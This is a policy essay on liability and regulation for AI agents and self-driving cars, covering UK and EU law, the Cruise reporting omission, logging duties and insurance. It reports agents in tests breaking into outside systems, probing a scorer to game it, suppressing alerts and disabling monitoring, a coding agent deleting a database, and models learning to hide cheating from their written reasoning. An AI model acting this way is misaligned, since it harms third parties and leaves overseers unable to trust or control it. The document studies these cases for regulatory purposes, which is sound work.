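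But the jury also heard from the programmer, who said that Coscia had asked for software that worked like a decoy. The pattern was evidence of Coscia's intent because he had ordered it. If the trading firm's agent had learned the same trick by itself, identical figures would prove nothing about what anyone at the firm wanted. When an agent pursues an unintended goal, the aim recorded in its logs is by definition one that no developer, deployer or user chose.

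An agent's behaviour is also weaker evidence of what it knew than of what it was trying to do. A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A human tester who believed that the targets were part of an exercise would not knowingly be breaking in. An agent could issue the same commands whether or not it had any information that the targets were real.

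Using agents' statements as evidence could also harm safety research. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", which is the kind of evidence a court would want. If such statements could help to convict a developer, the developer would have a reason to train its agents to stop writing them, and its staff would then find bad behaviour harder to detect.

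Goal-directedness is therefore more useful to a regulator or civil court than to a criminal court. It can show that an act was part of a persistent pattern, which helps identify what needs fixing, but it is weak evidence that a particular person deserves punishment.

Regulators could more simply define the infraction by the act, such as getting past a login or other barrier without the permission of the computer's owner. As with running a red light, nobody would have to discuss the agent's goals. The regulator would still have to decide whose permission counts. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, which the lawyer Zefang Wu discusses, the shoppers had agreed to the agent's visits but Amazon had not. That question can be difficult, but the people and companies involved can explain what they agreed to.

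### Harm before release

Under the Act, a car can commit an infraction only while an authorised feature is driving. Rules for AI agents that applied only to authorised products would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, however complete their list of infractions. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and Mishcon de Reya notes that one of the models was a pre-release version, so no company would have applied for authorisation yet.

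On a smaller scale, autonomous cars can also cause harm during testing. Uber's fatal crash in Arizona happened during a test, but the car had a person at the wheel and could only hit things on the road in front of it. A hacking agent that escapes from a test can reach computers anywhere, and it may be most dangerous before its developer has finished measuring what it can do.

Laboratory regulation is a better model for this stage. In Great Britain, a laboratory that genetically modifies micro-organisms must classify the work by risk and contain it accordingly. For the most dangerous classes, it needs the regulator's consent before starting, even if it never intends to sell anything. A similar rule could apply to AI developers that test powerful hacking agents with reduced safeguards. The developer would have to name the person in charge, show an outside expert how it had isolated the agents,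 and prove that it could shut them down.

Requiring a regulator to approve each test with reduced safeguards would slow some safety research, because developers reduce safeguards partly to learn how dangerous a model is. If each approval took three months, a developer could end up knowing less about its own model. Approving a testing facility once and then checking it regularly would cause less delay.

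### Existing rules that resemble parts of the scheme

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", the business that uses it. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to supervise it. The rules for these systems take effect in stages. The duties they set are roughly those of an authorised entity and a licensed operator.

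But the high-risk category depends mainly on use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so a coding agent like the one at PocketOS would usually fall outside it. Many providers also assess their own systems, whereas a British carmaker must satisfy the regulator. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits agents poorly because the EU designed it before they were widely used. The paper also criticises the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation and examines whether enforcement authorities have enough resources.

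The AI Act also generally excludes testing and development before a product reaches the market. But providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks from development as well as use. That could give European regulators some influence over tests like OpenAI's, at least for models the company also offers in Europe.

The United States relies more on voluntary commitments, including the auditing commitments AI companies made in 2026. An auditor could examine how a company isolates its agents during a test, which the British vehicle scheme would not cover. But an auditor cannot suspend an agent or order a company to retrain it, and an audit does not make anyone responsible for a particular agent. A company that hires its own auditor may also choose a lenient one.

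Eastland reports that in October a White House task force on AI told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, after Anthropic revealed another case of its models misbehaving. The task force did not specify the consequences for companies that failed to comply. The British Act, by contrast, makes it an offence for a self-driving company to withhold certain safety information from the regulator.

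## Proving what happened and paying the victim

The company that built or ran a system usually holds most of the evidence about what the system did. An injured pedestrian may know only that a car hit them, while the developer has the camera footage, the scoring rule and the test results. Even an expert with all of these may struggle to work out why a trained system acted as it did. A victim who proves their case can still go unpaid if the liable company has no money.

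### What a self-driving car would record

Britain is still deciding what a self-driving car must record. The Law Commissions wanted the car to record at least the date, time and location whenever its self-driving feature turns on or off, it asks someone to take over, or it detects a collision. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes draft United Nations guidelines that go further. Under these, a car would store a short line of text each time it starts or stops driving itself, a person touches the controls, it begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or it detects a collision. After a collision, it would also keep its sensor data, its movements, and the braking and steering that the software requested.

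For the driverless car that runs late signals, this would help a lot after the crash. The sensor data should show the colour of the light, and the braking request would show whether the software tried to stop. But there might be no record of the months before the crash, because a car that enters just after red and hits nobody has not made an emergency manoeuvre. The Department expects companies to report traffic infractions regularly, and is still asking how a company could tell that its car had committed one. One way would be to compare the car's position with the traffic authority's record of signal changes.

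None of these records would show why the car ran the light. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the government decided explainability did not need its own safety principle. That decision is defensible, since a regulator can establish an infraction without knowing the reason for it. Finding out whether the car ran the light to save time will require the developer's training records, which are not on the list.

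The Law Commissions proposed keeping the data for 39 months, which covers the three years an injured adult normally has to sue and allows three more months to retrieve the data. The government is considering this period, but it is too short for some claims. In England, the three years for an injured child start on their 18th birthday, so a 10-year-old hit in 2028 could sue until 2039, about eight years after the developer could have deleted the data. An insurer that pays a victim has two years from the settlement to sue whoever was responsible, so one that settles 30 months after the crash could still sue in month 54. Companies could instead keep the data from any crash that injures someone until the last possible claim has expired, which would cost little because such crashes are rare.

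Insurers also need access to the data, and the company that holds it may be the one they want to sue. The Law Commissions recommended a duty to disclose whatever an insurer needs to decide a claim. The 2024 Act lets the government impose this duty but doesn't require it to, and the law firm Hogan Lovells describes the issue as pivotal and unresolved. Without a duty, insurers would have to negotiate access by contract. DAC Beachcroft wants mandatory sharing in a standard format. Manufacturers generally accept that insurers need enough data to determine liability, but want to limit what else they share, partly because it may be commercially sensitive. That limit could prevent insurers from seeing the scoring rule.

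### What Cruise left out

Good records do not help much if the company gives a misleading account of them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Because it did not detect that she was underneath, it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. This was a detection error rather than the pursuit of an unintended goal, because pulling over was a normal manoeuvre.

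The dragging was the part of the accident for which the software was most clearly responsible. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise's employees did not mention it the next morning in a video call with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They tried to show footage of the accident, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash.

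NHTSA says in its consent order, a settlement with Cruise, that the company supplied the full video before filing its first written report. Someone still had to compare the two, and SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes the regulator as saying that this was how it discovered the omission. Cruise maintained that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, and it filed a corrected report the following month.

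Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. It also signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors could revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke the terms. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, but the other consequences were severe. Fortune (2024) reports that California suspended Cruise's driverless licence, the company's leaders left and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later closed. Nobody can say how much of this resulted from the omission rather than the crash, but the prospect of losing a licence gives a company a much stronger reason to be candid than $2 million in penalties.

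### The British candour offences

Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information the regulator requires. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

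Section 25 raises the maximum prison sentence to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Because a company can't be imprisoned, the Act also covers individuals. Regulations can require the company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information, and that person is also guilty of the company's section 24 offence unless they can prove they took proper care. A senior manager who consented to the offence is guilty too. Section 25 can probably apply to both, since they would have committed a section 24 offence.

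Cruise's reports would have been hard to defend under section 24. Section 25 would not have applied to the woman's injuries, because Cruise misled the regulator only after she was hurt. It could have applied if Cruise had said nothing and another of its cars had later dragged someone else.

These offences could also apply to the car that runs late signals. Suppose its developer relied on its simulator and wrongly but sincerely assured the regulator that the car almost never runs a red light. To avoid conviction, the developer would have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions, which would be difficult if it never checked the car at a real junction. After a serious injury, section 25 could apply too. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to look for unintended goals before describing a car as safe. But it covers only information that a company provides or has to provide, so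 the regulator still needs to request the relevant information.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

The Act also creates inspectors like those who investigate air, rail and marine accidents. They can enter premises, seize equipment and require people to provide information. They can investigate an incident that only had the potential to cause damage, so they could look into a late signal even if the car hit nobody. They identify causes and recommend improvements, but cannot assign blame or liability.

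Engineers may speak more openly to an inspector who cannot punish them. To protect this openness, the Department for Transport plans a "data-sharing firewall" that stops the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. An inspector who discloses information without legal authority commits an offence. Victims might therefore read in a published report that the scoring rule caused the crash but not be able to get the documents that prove it. The government has not yet decided whether courts can use the reports.

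This trade is reasonable for self-driving cars because British victims can claim from an insurer without proving why the car crashed, but it would be much worse for victims of AI agents, who usually have to prove a defect or carelessness before anyone pays them.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new product liability directive, lets a court require a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand, which is useful when the evidence is a large amount of simulator code.

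The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, but the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the required evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causation need only show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. This could matter a great deal in Germany, where judges normally have to be firmly convinced. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

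A pedestrian with a witness who saw the red light would have a plausible claim, and could ask for the scoring rule and the simulator's code. If the developer refused to hand them over, the court would presume that the car was defective. The pedestrian could also argue that running the light was an "obvious malfunction". The developer would reply that the software worked as trained, but that is a weak answer, and the court would probably look at what the car did. A collision with someone crossing the road is typical of this defect, so the court would also presume that the defect caused the injury.

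The directive does not specify how long companies must keep records, and a company cannot disclose a log it never made. Without a log, the claimant might have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. Companies such as PocketOS and Hugging Face also could not use these rules.

| Tool | Who gets the information | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK vehicle records | The regulator, and probably insurers | Show what the car did in a crash | May miss a dangerous habit before the crash |
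| UK candour offences | The regulator | Deter misleading safety claims | Depend on what the regulator asks for |
| UK no-blame investigation | Inspectors, and readers of their reports | Encourages staff to speak openly | Victims may be unable to use the evidence |
| EU disclosure and presumptions | The claimant | Can make up for missing proof | Apply only after harm, and not to companies' losses |

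The European rules are the most useful to someone who is already suing, while the British tools have a better chance of preventing the next crash. A country could adopt both, since a developer that must keep records for the regulator will also have those records to disclose in court.

### What an AI agent leaves behind

The law rarely requires anyone to keep records for a coding agent like the crash data a car stores. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, which rarely include coding agents.

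*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a suitable record, called "decision–action lineage". It traces an agent's work from the data it used through its decisions and actions to their effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For the PocketOS deletion, it would include the original instruction, the project rules, the file that contained the key, the deletion command and Railway's response. It should also include the model version and the settings that let the agent act without approval.

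Several companies hold parts of this record. Railway's log might show only that someone used PocketOS's key, while Cursor's would show that an agent used it. A legal duty to keep logs would therefore work better if it also required a common identifier for each agent, so that investigators could match the companies' logs.

Storing the log costs little, since an ordinary laptop could hold it. If an agent issues 20,000 commands a day at 2 kilobytes per entry, it produces 40 megabytes a day, or about 47 gigabytes in 39 months. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the entries may contain customers' personal data or passwords, which anyone who stole the log would have. The log should also be stored where the agent cannot change it, especially since OpenAI has found that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

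### Whether an agent's own words reveal its goal

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. This reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession" after the deletion, but it is not a reliable account of what caused an agent's behaviour.

A court should not assume that an agent's written reasoning is complete. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined cases in which a model had used the hint to reach its answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better or worse.

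An agent that used a forbidden shortcut may have been pursuing the test score even if its reasoning never mentions the score, so the omission is weak evidence of innocence. A clear statement of a forbidden aim is stronger evidence, particularly if the agent wrote it before acting and its next steps were consistent with that aim. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about how the scorer might check their work and then looked for information about it. Hundreds of transcripts with this pattern are much more convincing than one.

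Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Many products show users only a summary of the reasoning, so claimants have to get the original from the developer.

Experiments can test an explanation without relying on what the agent says. An expert could rebuild OpenAI's test in a properly isolated network and run it 1,000 times, telling only half the agents that the scorer checks just the final answer. If 20 of the agents who were told this tried to break out, compared with 300 of the others, that would be strong evidence that beliefs about the scorer drove most of the attempts. For the driverless car, an engineer could test whether late entries become more common when a trip is behind schedule. These experiments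 need the same model and a faithful copy of its surroundings, so a developer should keep both after a serious incident.

### Making the insurer pay first

Proving a system's goal can take years, and an injured person may need money for care and rent within weeks. Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with this by making the car's insurer pay the victim before anyone settles who was to blame:

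1. The car must be an insured vehicle that the government recognises as able to drive itself safely.
2. It must have caused the accident, at least in part, while driving itself on a road or in another public place in Great Britain.
3. Someone must have suffered injury, death or property damage. The Act excludes damage to the car itself, and caps the amount for other property.
4. The insurer pays, minus a reduction if the victim's own carelessness contributed.
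5. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim.

An insurer cannot use policy terms to avoid this duty. A policy may limit what an insured person receives if they made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. But the insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, and can try to recover the money from the person who tampered with the car.

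#### The pedestrian's claim

Suppose the driverless car enters a junction 0.3 seconds after the light turns red and hits a pedestrian, whose injuries and lost earnings come to £400,000. The car's data show that it was driving itself. Because the pedestrian stepped out before their signal turned green, the insurer and the pedestrian's lawyer agree on a 20% reduction, and the insurer pays £320,000. The pedestrian does not have to see the scoring rule, find a defect or prove that anyone was careless.

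The insurer now wants the money back. If the developer was liable to the pedestrian for £320,000, it is liable to the insurer for the same amount. But the insurer has to prove the developer was liable, most likely by showing that the car was defective under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. English courts can order the developer to disclose documents that damage its case, but there are no presumptions like those in the European directive. If the claim fails or the developer is bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss and the pedestrian keeps the money.

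For a single £320,000 claim, the insurer may decide that a dispute over simulator code would cost too much. The ride company's premiums would then rise, and the developer would pay nothing for its mistake. If the same insurer covers the whole fleet and has paid 30 such claims, it has £9.6 million to recover and can easily afford the experts. Insurers are therefore better placed than individual victims to hold a developer responsible for a learned habit, provided they get the data.

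The same rule would have helped the woman in San Francisco if the accident had happened in Britain and the car had qualified. The Act covers accidents that an automated car only partly caused, so she could have claimed from the car's insurer, which could then have pursued the human driver. If a self-driving car has no insurance, the victim could probably turn as a last resort to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund to pay victims of uninsured drivers. The government is still working out the details with the Bureau.

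### Compulsory insurance for AI agents

A government could apply the same approach to AI agents by requiring developers or deployers to buy insurance that pays victims first. This would help someone whose loss was caused by a small deployer with no assets. But the insurance may be harder to price than motor insurance, because motor insurers have decades of claims to work from, while last year's claims for agents may be a poor guide to the risks of this year's model. It would also be harder to enforce, because agents have no equivalent of the number plate that lets police quickly check whether a car is insured.

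Many businesses do not know whether their existing insurance covers an agent. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas describes "silent AI" cover, in which a policy neither includes nor excludes losses from AI. A policy that covers hacking by outsiders, for example, might not cover a company's own agent deleting its database. Douglas cites a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI losses. The article also says silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks, but does not name the report behind that figure.

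Insurers disagree about how to handle AI. Anat Lior, who also advises an insurer, told Douglas that existing policies could adapt and that broad exclusions were unlikely because so many businesses use AI. There is already some evidence against that prediction. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its business policies. These examples don't show that most insurers exclude AI, but a business whose policy doesn't mention AI can no longer assume that it will renew without an exclusion.

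Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering policies through the Lloyd's market that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. These policies suit failures such as a chatbot's accuracy falling from 95% to 85%. They may be less suited to unintended goals, because an agent can perform very well on the measure in the policy while causing harm in another way.

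The hardest problem for insurers is that many customers use the same model. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of an agent causing a $500,000 loss. The insurer expects 100 claims costing $50 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be between about $40 million and $60 million, and the insurer can set a sensible premium. But if one faulty update causes the same harmful behavior in every agent, all 10,000 businesses could claim $5 billion in total in the same year. That could bankrupt the insurer, even though the average annual loss could be the same as when losses are independent.

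Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a lot of power. If no insurer will cover a type of agent, the requirement becomes a ban. That might be acceptable for tests of powerful hacking agents, but it would be excessive for a small company that uses an agent to sort its email. Voluntary insurance could still improve ordinary deployments, for example if insurers charge a customer less when its agent cannot delete backups.

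### A compensation fund

A fund could pay victims when nobody can identify the agent's owner or the liable company is insolvent. The European directive allows but does not require governments to set up such schemes for victims of defective products, preferably without public money. An AI fund could be financed by a small charge on the sale of agents, much as a tax on each dose finances the American vaccine fund. A 0.5% charge on $20 billion of annual sales would raise $100 million a year.

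The fund would still need rules about causation and the kinds of loss it covers. If it paid for purely financial losses, a single agent that disrupted thousands of businesses could empty it. If it covered only physical injury, it would have paid nothing in the PocketOS or Hugging Face cases. A flat charge also takes the same amount from careful and careless developers. The fund could correct this by recovering money from companies that were at fault, as British motor insurers can, and by charging more for products with a bad record.

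A fund makes most sense as a last resort. Hugging Face knows who attacked it, and OpenAI can afford to pay, so Hugging Face's difficulty is establishing liability. A fund would be more valuable to the victim of an untraceable agent running on a model that anyone can download.

### Losses larger than any company

The developer in the earlier example had $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster. No private insurer would sell it a $200 billion policy. Under Weil's punitive damages, the company would pay for this risk in advance, but the money would go to victims of smaller accidents rather than into a reserve for the disaster.

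Nuclear power offers a partial model. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to this amount, and Congress would have to decide how to handle further losses. Pooling gives each operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, which would be useful among AI developers too.

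Pooling would cover less of the loss for AI. If ten developers each promised $4 billion and the responsible company had $1 billion of insurance, victims with $200 billion in losses would have $41 billion to share, leaving $159 billion uncovered. Governments would probably pay some of that, as they do after earthquakes, and taxpayers would then be insuring the developers for free. A legal cap on liability would make this worse, because each company would know in advance how much of the harm it could ignore.

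Regulators could at least find out beforehand how much a company can pay. The 2024 Act aims to ensure that the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle is in good financial standing, and the Department for Transport has asked whether insurance should count towards this. A regulator could apply the same check before a developer tests an especially dangerous agent. Every developer would fail the check if the possible loss were $200 billion, so the regulator would have to decide whether the test was safe enough to run.
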